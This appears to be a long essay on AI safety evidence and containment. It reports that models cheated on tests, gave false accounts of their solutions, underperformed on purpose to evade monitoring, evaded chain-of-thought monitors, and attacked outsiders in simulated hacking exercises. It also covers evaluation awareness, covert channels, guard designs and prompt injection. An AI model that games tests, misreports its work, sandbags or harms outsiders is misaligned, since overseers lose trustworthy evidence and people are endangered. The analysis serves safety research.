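Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Still, Mythos 5 could have scored well on a pre-deployment test made up of questions about right and wrong.

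Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that alignment training carries over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lack the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm it. They call the model's thinking "motivated reasoning" because its invalid inferences about the developer always supported the conclusion that he was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

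Some models also exploit the test itself. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tried to measure how well the model could handle long software tasks. METR detected more cheating (exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies) than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's published account, which weakens it as evidence for the public.

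### Models that recognise a test

People may behave better when they know an examiner is watching. AI models now often produce reasoning about whether they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Researchers look for it mainly in the chain of thought, the text a model generates before it answers or acts.

OpenAI calls it "metagaming" when a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, and "oversight gaming" when the model then acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. In a September 2026 revision to the GPT-6 Astra system card, the company added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

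The problem seems to have grown since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as summarized by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Mowshowitz infers that future Astra models will always be aware of being evaluated unless OpenAI changes course. That goes further than the finding on evaluation awareness, though the finding does point in that direction.

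Fewer visible signs of test awareness may not mean that a model is less aware. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the newer model might be less aware, or its awareness might just be less visible to evaluators.

A model's awareness of being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line in the prompt that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the earlier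 Fable 5.1.

peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. The comparison covers one artificial task, and peralice chose the line because it had seemed the most telling one in earlier work. But the experiment varied what the model was told and measured what it did, which is better evidence than counting remarks in its reasoning. peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a wider set of tasks and at first took some runs flagged as cheating for errors by the graders, because the model's account of its own solutions was so convincing. On closer inspection, the account was false.

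### Why newer models behaved better

The July incident led to the most informative disagreement about evaluation awareness. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to measure how often each would attack an outsider. The scenarios began after earlier attempts at the exercise had failed, as in the real incident. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason stated in its chain of thought when it held back.

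| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
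| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zeros at the bottom of the table have different explanations. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where an attack was easier. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the reason a developer would want to see. Even so, Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3% suggests that each model had roughly 300 runs, and by the rule of three, no attempts in 300 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to 1%.

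Anthropic and AISI agree that Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 behaved much better, but they differ on the possible reasons, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), a news report on their two investigations. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were being tested.

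The table fits Anthropic's explanation, since the newer models' stated reasons were usually that an attack would be harmful or outside their task. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Anthropic models raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. They also read Opus 5.5's reasoning in the recreated incident and found that its suspicion of a test generally led it not to attack.

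Both explanations could be true, and these data don't show how much each contributed. Looking only at runs in which a model voiced no suspicion would help a little, but as Apollo noted, a model may not show its awareness. So AISI's caution seems right. The newer models may well be safer, but a developer can't take the whole improvement as evidence of how they will behave in real use.

Tests can also overstate the danger, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would not do to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence, partly because some models produce the same reasoning in real deployment. If they are right, failing a test should be treated as stronger evidence than passing one.

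Making a test realistic enough that a model cannot distinguish it from real work would remedy this, but that realism conflicts with safety. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI deliberately gave the models internet access, which was then its standard practice in such tests but no longer is. In the simulated exercises, which had no internet connection, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

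Collecting evidence before deployment can itself expose outsiders to the system. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm from models "regardless of whether they behave as expected". Even a developer committed to proving a system trustworthy before deployment needs containment while it gathers the evidence.

### Safety cases and the role of understanding

Defenders of the trust-first view can reply that no serious industry relies on testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby make this point about aircraft, which reached a target of one failure in a billion hours without being tested for 115,000 years. Engineers first list the hazards and change the design to remove or reduce them. They then write requirements for safe behaviour, a specification of how the system will meet them, and the program itself. Finally, they check that the specification meets the requirements, that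 the program meets the specification, and that anything extra in the program, such as an unused part of a software library, does no harm.

A safety case organizes this work into claims, evidence and arguments. Each broad claim rests on narrower ones, and the narrowest rest on observations, measurements or experiments. A reviewer can then challenge a specific step in the argument instead of giving a general opinion of the system.

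This prior work also lets engineers conclude more from the same test. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who are already 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous faults. If the system then runs for *n* hours without failure, they can expect about another 10*n* hours without failure. Engineers who know nothing else about the system would have only an even chance of another *n*. Combined with staged use, this tenfold gain makes the necessary testing feasible.

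For aircraft software, the 95% comes from near-complete understanding of the critical parts. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for AI components and think these components may not qualify for the tenfold gain, so they prefer to rely on guards. A safety case for an AI model can have the same structure as one for an aircraft but much weaker support for its lowest-level claims.

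The idea of writing safety cases for AI anyway attracted a good deal of work in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that companies share lessons on producing and reviewing them, and that governments consider using them to check compliance with future regulation. In the same year, Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen, in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments that a developer could make into four kinds:

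- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** the system might be able to, but the measures around it would prevent this.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause a catastrophe but will behave as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that have earned credibility judge the system to be safe.

They expected developers to need the kinds of argument further down the list as systems became more powerful. Much of this has since happened. OpenAI can no longer use the inability argument for GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity risks, because it rates the model's capability in that area as Critical. The argument is also weaker for other risks, because it depends on models doing their best in capability tests. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

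The trustworthiness argument is the purest form of the trust-first view. Its main evidence is good behaviour in tests, so it is the argument most weakened by evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The deference argument relies on advisers, whose own trustworthiness somebody would have to establish. A developer can also make the remaining argument, control, before deployment, but that argument is about containment.

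### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call for safety documentation before reinforcement learning runs and specify what it should contain and who should review it. 卜 describes the scheme in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for a Chinese financial news site. The documentation must cover alignment training, isolation of the environments in which the model acts, and real-time monitoring. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, it combines a trustworthiness argument with a control argument.

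The guidelines call for staff to review the alignment training data, fix flawed tasks that would let a model score well by cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour. Staff also isolate the model behind several layers of security and keep attacking these barriers to find weaknesses. Monitoring must catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

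Someone outside the group that wrote the safety case then looks for weaknesses in its argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent that the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and any of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new discovery, such as a security flaw in the isolated environment, might invalidate the case.

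The dissent and the vetoes address a common weakness of safety cases: the people who write them usually want the system to be approved. But everyone in the process the guidelines describe works for OpenAI, except for auditors, who get enough access to check the claims. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

OpenAI acknowledges that these safety cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. An aircraft maker can apply much of what it learned from earlier aircraft, because the physics stays the same. If OpenAI is right, evidence about one generation of AI models is less useful for judging the next, so developers need fresh evidence for each new generation, when they have had the least time to collect it.

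The trust-first premises imply that OpenAI should not start a training run whose failure could be catastrophic until it can make a rigorous case for going ahead. OpenAI's guidelines instead allow training on a less rigorous case, provided that nobody with a veto objects. Because the evidence about the model itself is still incomplete, much of that case depends on whether the isolation and monitoring work.

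## What containment and isolation are

Isolation removes a system's connections to the outside, or never creates them. Containment limits how far the damage spreads when something goes wrong. The research group with the shared supercomputer could isolate its agent from the internet by running it on a machine with no outside link. The agent then couldn't contact a stranger's server, and a stranger couldn't send it hostile instructions, but it could still ruin the group's files. If the group instead made the agent work on disposable copies, with a cap on computing time, it would contain many of the agent's mistakes even if the agent stayed connected to the internet.

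Isolation is often a means of containment, but each can exist without the other. A control program in a chemical plant might have no outside connection and still be able to open a valve and poison the nearby town. The refund assistant with a fixed daily total is contained but not isolated.

A description of a system as "isolated" should specify what it is isolated from, and a description of it as "contained" should specify the boundary and the kind of failure being contained. For example, an agent that can write only to its own project folder is contained with respect to other groups' files, but its misleading results can still reach people outside the project.

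*Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues, 2025) warns of "excessive agency" when designers don't sufficiently constrain a system's functionality, permissions or autonomy. For the supercomputer agent, functionality means the tools it has, permissions cover the files those tools can access, and autonomy refers to the steps it can take without asking. Removing its web browser isolates it from websites, while narrowing its permissions or requiring approval for a step is mostly containment.

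### Related safety measures

People often use "containment" loosely for any measure that makes an AI system safer. Four other measures work differently from containment, although a designer may combine them all.

| Measure | What it changes | Example | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation | Which connections exist | The agent's computer has no internet link | Harm through the remaining connections |
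| Containment | How far a failure spreads | The agent edits only disposable copies | Harm inside the boundary |
| Limiting abilities | What the system could do anywhere | The developer leaves hacking out of its training | Harm from the abilities it keeps |
| Restricting users | Who can give it tasks | Only group members have accounts | The system's own mistakes |
| Monitoring | What people know about its actions | A program flags edits to the energy diagnostic | Harm done before anyone responds |
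| Shutdown | Whether it keeps running | Operators can end its jobs | Effects that outlast it |

A barrier protects only the place where it is built, unlike limits on a model's abilities, which apply wherever the model runs. Monitoring is part of a barrier only when it can stop an action in time. For example, a program that flags an edit and holds it for approval helps contain the agent, but one that writes a report for the next morning mainly helps people repair any damage.

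### Distance and containment buildings

Nuclear engineers relied on isolation first. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the US agency that owned the early reactors, put its large ones on remote land without containment buildings. By 1948 its safety advisers had a rule of thumb for how much land to keep clear, which they published in 1950. It gives the radius *R* in miles from the reactor's heat output *P* in kilowatts:

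*R* = 0.01 × √*P*

The advisers assumed that half the radioactive fission products would escape in a cloud, and that a person at the boundary would receive 300 roentgens, enough to cause severe illness and sometimes death. A 10-megawatt reactor produces 10,000 kilowatts of heat. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so the radius is one mile. A modern plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, so the radius is about 17 miles and the circle covers about 940 square miles, roughly three times the land area of New York City.

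In *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors* (1955), McCullough, Mills and Teller, members of the AEC's safety committee, observed that a remote site was a simple way to protect the public but that power stations usually had to be near their customers. They recommended gas-tight buildings. They believed that a runaway reactor would not explode like a bomb, so for many designs a building could hold in the fission products.

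General Electric had already designed a large steel enclosure for a reactor at West Milton, New York, and almost all later US power reactors had containment buildings. In 1962 the AEC adopted new siting rules based on a "maximum credible accident", in which the fuel melted but the containment building held. This was a compromise between assuming the worst conceivable accident, which would have restricted reactors to sites hundreds of miles from towns, and assuming that every safety feature worked, which would have allowed them anywhere. The rules still required some distance from towns, but regulators now calculated it on the assumption that the building would hold.

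The containment building at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was tested in March 1979, when a reactor lost cooling water and about half its core melted. Under the old rule, the plant would have needed nearly 17 miles of empty land around it, but Harrisburg, the state capital, is only about 10 miles away. The building held even when hydrogen burned inside it, though some other US containment buildings of the time could not have withstood the pressure. People nearby received a smaller average dose than a chest X-ray gives. Most of the radioactive gas that escaped got out through pipes that carried reactor water through the containment wall to a neighbouring building.

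The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had no full containment building. In April 1986 a power surge and explosions destroyed the reactor and spread radioactive material across Europe. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people that year. They cleared the area within 30 kilometres (about 19 miles) of the reactor. The 1950 rule gives a radius of about 18 miles for a reactor of that size, though heavy contamination also fell well outside the cleared zone.

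The two accidents are good evidence for containment buildings, but the reactors also differed. At Chernobyl, a rise in power could, under some conditions, make the reaction speed up further. Three decades earlier, McCullough and colleagues had singled out this property as particularly dangerous. The resulting accident was far more violent than the one at Three Mile Island, and a similar building might not have contained it. How a system behaves inside a barrier therefore matters even when its designer relies on the barrier.

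Three Mile Island also illustrates the limits of shutdown. The reactor's chain reaction stopped within seconds of the first fault, but heat from radioactive decay later melted the core. McCullough and colleagues estimated this heat at 0.07 × *t*^−0.2 of normal power, *t* seconds after shutdown. After an hour it is still about 1.4%, or nearly 38 megawatts for a reactor of that size. An AI agent can also leave things behind when operators stop it, such as altered files or jobs still running on other machines.

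A barrier can also encourage people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. In 1956, a group of companies applied to build an advanced reactor within thirty miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's advisers found too little information to assure the public's safety at that site, but the AEC granted a construction permit anyway (Walker, 2000, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*). An AI developer may similarly use up its safety margin if it gives an agent more power because the agent's enclosure seems strong.

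### Containment in biology

Biologists turned to containment before they knew how dangerous their experiments were. In 1974 a group of prominent researchers called for a voluntary halt to some experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether an altered bacterium might spread disease. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and concluded that most of the work could go ahead with safeguards. They said researchers should design containment into each experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk.

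The Asilomar statement combined physical and biological barriers. The physical barriers ranged from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms with airlocks. The biological barriers were host bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory and DNA carriers that could grow only in those hosts. A bacterium that got past the physical barriers would therefore probably die.

This is close to the containment-first view, since nobody had to prove beforehand that the organisms were harmless. But the scientists still had to estimate the risk, and they advised against some experiments because no available containment seemed good enough. AI developers also lack a good equivalent of the weakened bacterium. They can encrypt a model's weights, but once an outsider has a usable copy, it can run on any computer powerful enough.

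Laboratories commonly use four biosafety levels, each combining working practices, equipment and building design. Level 1 is for microbes not known to make healthy adults ill, which staff can handle on an open bench. At level 2, for moderate hazards such as *Salmonella*, staff restrict entry and use safety cabinets for work that could create splashes or airborne droplets. Level 3 is for agents that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the ventilation draws air inwards. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, staff wear suits with their own air supply or handle the viruses inside sealed cabinets.

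### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic borrowed the idea in 2023 for its AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, each level originally specified the protections a model would need once it reached a certain capability. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. The levels were still central to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which defined them as sets of technical and operational measures.

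They have since lost that role. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, calls for a strong argument that a system is safe rather than for a numbered level. Anthropic explains that it can't yet specify in detail which tests or protections will be adequate, and concedes that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment. Reviewers of a safety argument have to judge whether its reasoning holds, whereas a biosafety inspector can check a physical fact such as which way the air flows.

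Anthropic still uses the term "ASL-3 protections" for a set of measures. It promises to maintain or improve them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Version 3.4 of the policy was still the latest when the company last updated its policy page, on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Two days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

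A model under ASL-3 protections is much less enclosed than a microbe in a level 3 laboratory. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) divides the measures into two groups. Deployment safeguards consist of tailoring access to different users, checking requests and responses in real time, examining some of them more closely afterwards, and responding quickly when someone finds a way round the checks. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, for example by requiring several people to authorise access and granting it only temporarily.

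The public can use the model while the weights stay inside the company. These measures are mainly aimed at theft and human misuse. For models that might sabotage their developer's work, version 3.4 recommends measures such as restricting what they can reach inside the company, reviewing the code they write and monitoring what they do.

### The confinement problem

In computing, the idea goes back at least to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which describes a customer who wants to run somebody else's program on private data. For instance, a firm might use a borrowed tax program on its accounts. The program has to read the accounts to do its job, but the firm wants to stop it from passing them to the program's owner.

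Lampson's first rule, total isolation, forbids the program to call any other program. The rule is sufficient but, as he said, quite impractical, because it also rules out the operating system, which programs need even to read a file. If the program may use other programs, the customer must either trust them or confine them too. The operating system can't be confined, so the customer has to trust it.

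Data could still leak out, and Lampson sorted the routes into three categories. *Storage channels* are places, such as files, where the program can write data for its owner to read later. *Legitimate channels* are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as a bill whose amount also encodes some of the data. *Covert channels* are features of the computer that nobody intended for communication. For example, a program can alternate between heavy and light use of the machine to signal to another program that notices the changes in speed. The signal may be slow and noisy, but a suitable code can make it reliable as long as the first program has some effect on the machine.

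Lampson argued that a trustworthy operating system could block these routes. It could control access to storage, let the customer determine the bill, and make the program use the machine in a pattern that the customer had set. But he doubted that anyone could find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and he warned that enforcement could take substantial resources. Later work on timing signals supported this warning. To block those signals, a system would have to give each program a clock that depended only on that program's own activity, and the person using the program could still look at a wall clock.

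An easier option is to accept some leakage and cap its rate. Suppose engineers limit a covert channel to one bit per second. A 16-character password, at eight bits per character, would leak in about two minutes. A one-terabyte file of model weights contains 8 trillion bits and would take about 250,000 years. The cap protects the weights but not the password, so whether a system is "contained" can depend on how much information would be enough to do harm.

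Confinement addresses only leaks, one of the two dangers Lampson identified. The other is that the program may do its job badly, and he knew of no general technical solution to that short of certifying the program. He pointed out that the customer at least has evidence of wrong answers, but usually has no sign of a leak.

### Sealed advisers

Suppose a hospital runs a model on a computer with no network connection, and the model's only output is text on a screen. Doctors use its advice to treat patients. The model is isolated from the internet, but it can still affect patients through the doctors. The isolation doesn't protect patients from bad advice if the doctors can't tell that it's wrong.

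The hospital can contain this risk by limiting the effects of the advice. It might let the model suggest only approved doses, or require a second opinion that doesn't draw on the model. Without such limits, safety depends on whether the advice is good, so the hospital needs all the evidence about the model that the trust-first approach demands. Complete isolation would avoid the problem but make the model unusable.

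### Stolen and published weights

Containing a model's actions and containing its weights are separate tasks, and a claim about one is not evidence about the other. If a thief copies the weights of a perfectly contained agent, the original stays contained, but the thief can run the copy with any tools and for any purpose.

How much protection a model's weights need depends on who might try to steal them. For its more dangerous capability thresholds, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy recommends security roughly in line with SL4. The research organisation RAND defined this level, which is meant to stop most standard operations by the world's leading hacking organisations. Even a strong standard may not cover every attacker. In May 2025, Anthropic amended its ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders and by insiders working under a state's influence.

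Some developers deliberately publish their models' weights, after which they cannot monitor every copy, shut them all down or withdraw them. The published weights do not include any checks that the developers ran around the model on their own computers. The weights retain the effects of training, including a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often remove that tendency with further training.

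Published weights can still make isolation easier for the user. The hospital could download a model and run it on the sealed computer so that patient data never leaves the building. It can't do this with a model that runs only on a developer's servers. Outside researchers can also study the weights directly. For a model that can't do catastrophic harm, these may be good reasons to publish.

If a model could do such harm, a single careless or malicious user may be enough to cause it, however careful the others are. Publishing the weights leaves a containment-first designer with no boundary to rely on, so the designer must either keep them private or first show that the model lacks the dangerous abilities. Whether trust or containment comes first hardly matters here, since both views require evidence before publication.

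### Similar models from rivals

Containment can also work perfectly and still make little difference to the world. If one developer keeps a model with dangerous hacking skills behind strong barriers, but a rival releases a similar model with weak barriers within months, criminals will use the rival's model.

Anthropic gave this problem as the reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It therefore separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

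This argument serves companies that want to keep building models, but it applies mainly to misuse, where an attacker can choose among suppliers. If a developer's own agent damages a hospital's computers, a similar agent elsewhere doesn't reduce the harm to patients. A few months' delay can also be valuable, especially in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the time to repair flaws. Delay helps less against a danger that can't be fixed quickly, such as a new biological weapon.

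Each developer's precautions are still worthwhile when there are many developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that when many organisations can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously, because both misuse and loss of control depend on each developer's safeguards. But no developer can contain a competitor's model, so addressing the risk from competitors' models requires common rules as well as good engineering.

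### Where the analogies fail

A nuclear power station sends out electricity through cables that can't carry radioactive material, so engineers can seal that material in and still supply power. But an AI system's useful and harmful effects often leave by the same route. The channel that carries a correct repair to a program can also carry a malicious change, so a barrier has to block only the malicious change or limit both.

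A copied file of model weights doesn't wear out, whereas radioactive material decays and a weakened bacterium dies outside the laboratory. Anyone who has the file can also make more copies.

The most important difference from reactors and microbes is that an AI agent may plan around its barrier. Microbes can evolve resistance to a drug, but they do so without foresight. Engineers can therefore learn a good deal about containing reactors and microbes from how often pumps, seals and filters fail by accident. An AI agent pursuing a goal may try one route, learn from the failure and try another, so the first gap it uses may be one that an accident would almost never expose.

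Lampson's problem is a closer match, because the program's owner may be trying to get data out. In his examples, though, the owner has to design the program in advance to leak the data. A capable AI agent can devise a way to leak data during the task, and a person trying to misuse the agent may do the same. To find out whether a barrier will hold around such an agent, engineers have to measure how often the barrier's parts break and also have skilled people and other AI models search for a way through.

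## How to build a system around an untrusted AI component

An agent that searches for gaps may find any weak part of its enclosure, so engineers want containment to depend on only a few parts, each simple enough to examine. Bloomfield and Rushby note that their methods closely resemble those engineers developed earlier for using purchased software of uncertain quality in critical equipment.

### How much credit the AI gets

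Suppose an AI flies a survey drone that must stay over one field. Its developer could argue from training and test flights that the AI will not stray. Or the developer could add an ordinary navigation unit to track the drone's position and a conventional guidance system to take over at the boundary. The argument that the drone will stay over the field would then still hold if the AI turned out to be trying to leave.

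These two arguments are at the trustworthiness and dependability ends of Bloomfield and Rushby's spectrum. A developer can also rely partly on the AI's good behaviour, for example by using the guidance system to support the claim that the system is safe, and the AI's training to support only the claim that takeovers will be rare.

Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability end because nobody understands a large model well enough to keep faults out of it. The main alternative to keeping faults out is to accept that the model will have them and stop them from causing harm. Engineers can also plan to recover after a failure, but recovery is no use when the harm is irreversible.

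Fixing a model's faults as they appear may not help much either. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, in which two systems each fail seriously about once in a million uses. The first has 100 serious faults that each show up once in 100 million uses. The second has 100,000 that each show up once in 100 billion uses. After a billion uses, the first system's developer has seen practically every fault and can repair them. The second system's developer has seen only about 1% of the faults, so even perfect repairs leave the failure rate almost unchanged. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that large models are like the second system. They expect minor failures to become rarer as models improve, but see little reason to expect the same of serious ones.

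Bloomfield and Rushby also want the guard to be outside the model. Safeguards that developers train into a model depend on how the model interprets a situation, so one misinterpretation can cause both the model and its safeguards to fail. They worry that companies will drop their external checks as models improve, making the resulting products less dependable.

### Guards that have to see

The drone's guard needs only the drone's position, which a conventional navigation system can supply. A guard on a self-driving car needs the positions of pedestrians, and Bloomfield and Rushby admit that finding these usually takes AI, so the guard itself would depend on the kind of untrusted component it was meant to check.

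One response is a cruder guard, such as an emergency brake that reacts to any object ahead. Engineers can build some versions without AI, but braking doesn't address every hazard. One American study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. A crude guard also intervenes too often, for instance by braking hard for a cardboard box.

A guard that relies on the main system's perception has a worse problem, because it will miss any pedestrian the main system misses. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that checked the car's actions against the same data would have lacked that prediction too.

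Bloomfield and Rushby's compromise resembles the protection in a nuclear power station. The ordinary control system runs the plant, a second system intervenes if conditions approach the edge of the safe range, and a third shuts the reactor down. Only the shutdown system has to meet the highest standard. In a car, a second AI system with its own sensors could steer away from trouble early, and a simple emergency brake would be the last resort. The safety argument depends only on the brake. The purpose of the second AI system is to make emergency stops rare enough for passengers to tolerate.

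Sometimes designers can change the task instead. A driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians. For the research group's agent on the shared supercomputer, a counter is enough to guard computing time, but guarding against misleading diagnoses would require knowledge of physics.

### Rules for granting access

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, lists design principles that engineers still use. Most of them apply to AI agents with little change.

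The best-known design principle is least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its current task requires. An agent diagnosing a group's failed simulation needs to read that run's logs, but only until it has finished, and it doesn't need the group's other files. If it then has to restart the run, the group can let it submit one job and withdraw the permission when the job ends.

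Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted systems to deny access by default. Forgetting a command is much safer when an administrator lists the commands an agent may use, because a task fails and somebody complains. If the administrator instead lists the commands the agent may not use, a forgotten one leaves a hole that may go unnoticed for years. Kasneci and Kasneci apply the same default to instructions, saying that software should refuse to act on any instruction whose source it can't identify.

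The system also needs to check permissions at every access. If it checks only when a file is opened, an agent that opens a file at nine can keep changing it all afternoon, even if the group withdraws the agent's right to change files at noon.

The checking software belongs to the trusted computing base, so it should be small. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers separate the parts of a system that prevent harm from the parts that do the useful work, and protect the first group from the second. The simulation's energy diagnostic could run as a short program under an account that the agent can't use. The agent could then rewrite thousands of lines of simulation code but couldn't edit the few hundred that might reveal its mistake. The group would still have to make sure that the diagnostic received genuine data.

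Finally, the component that proposes an action should not be the one that authorises it. Kasneci and Kasneci would let a model draft plans and request tools, while software outside the model decides what to allow and records the evidence and the rule behind each decision. If the agent requests a looser tolerance, a small program can compare the request with a range the scientists chose beforehand and send anything outside it to a person. A second copy of the same model would be a poor choice for this check, since whatever misled the first copy could easily mislead the second.

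All of this makes the system less convenient to use, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people will apply protection correctly only if it is easy to use. A scientist who has to approve forty requests a day will probably stop reading them or give the agent broad permissions so that the requests stop.

### The Simplex arrangement

Access rules are less help when a component has to control something dangerous in order to be useful. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an arrangement for this case called Simplex. It combines a capable controller that nobody has verified, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. It works like this:

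1. The capable controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the simple controller could still bring the system to safety from that state, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If not, the monitor blocks the command and the simple controller takes over.
5. When the system is well clear of danger, the monitor can hand control back.

Suppose an AI drives a warehouse robot towards a wall. The brakes can slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs *v*²/4 metres to stop from a speed of *v* metres per second. A state is recoverable if the wall is at least that far away. The monitor checks ten times a second.

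When the robot is 3 metres from the wall and moving at 3 metres per second, the AI outputs a command to accelerate by 1 metre per second every second. After a tenth of a second, the robot would be moving at 3.1 metres per second, with 2.70 metres left and a stopping distance of 2.40 metres, so the monitor allows the command. The AI then outputs the same command again. After another tenth of a second, the robot would be moving at 3.2 metres per second, with 2.38 metres left and a stopping distance of 2.56 metres, so the monitor blocks it. The simple controller brakes instead, and the robot stops about 30 centimetres from the wall.

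The monitor works regardless of why the AI told the robot to accelerate, so the robot would stop in time even if the AI were trying to hit the wall. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. The airliner flies under a sophisticated controller but stays within the conditions that a simpler controller, based on the older 747's, can handle.

This only works if engineers have a precise definition of the harm, accurate measurements of the present state, a reliable prediction of what each command will do, and a simple controller that works from every state the monitor allows. A wet floor would make the robot's stopping formula wrong, so they have to calculate with the most slippery floor and the most worn brakes they expect. The AI must also have no way to reach the motors except through the monitor.

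Much of this knowledge is missing when an agent works on an open-ended task. Nobody has a formula for how close a research project is to a misleading conclusion. No controller can undo some actions, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. Stopping may also be unsafe. A warehouse robot can nearly always brake, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's patient records could leave doctors without either the old system or the new one.

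Parts of an open-ended task can still have the right structure. The research group could save a checkpoint before each change the agent makes and restore it if a check fails. A state would then count as recoverable if a good copy existed somewhere the agent couldn't reach. This would protect the group's files, but it wouldn't protect a scientist who had already published a false result.

### Keeping untrusted text from steering an agent

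Agents that read emails and web pages are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a document and hopes that the agent follows them. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text. In Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, the computer scientist Florian Tramèr says that models have become better at telling instructions from data but are still very far from reliable. A filter that catches 99% of attacks doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker's job is to find the 1% it misses, as Willison (2025) points out in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

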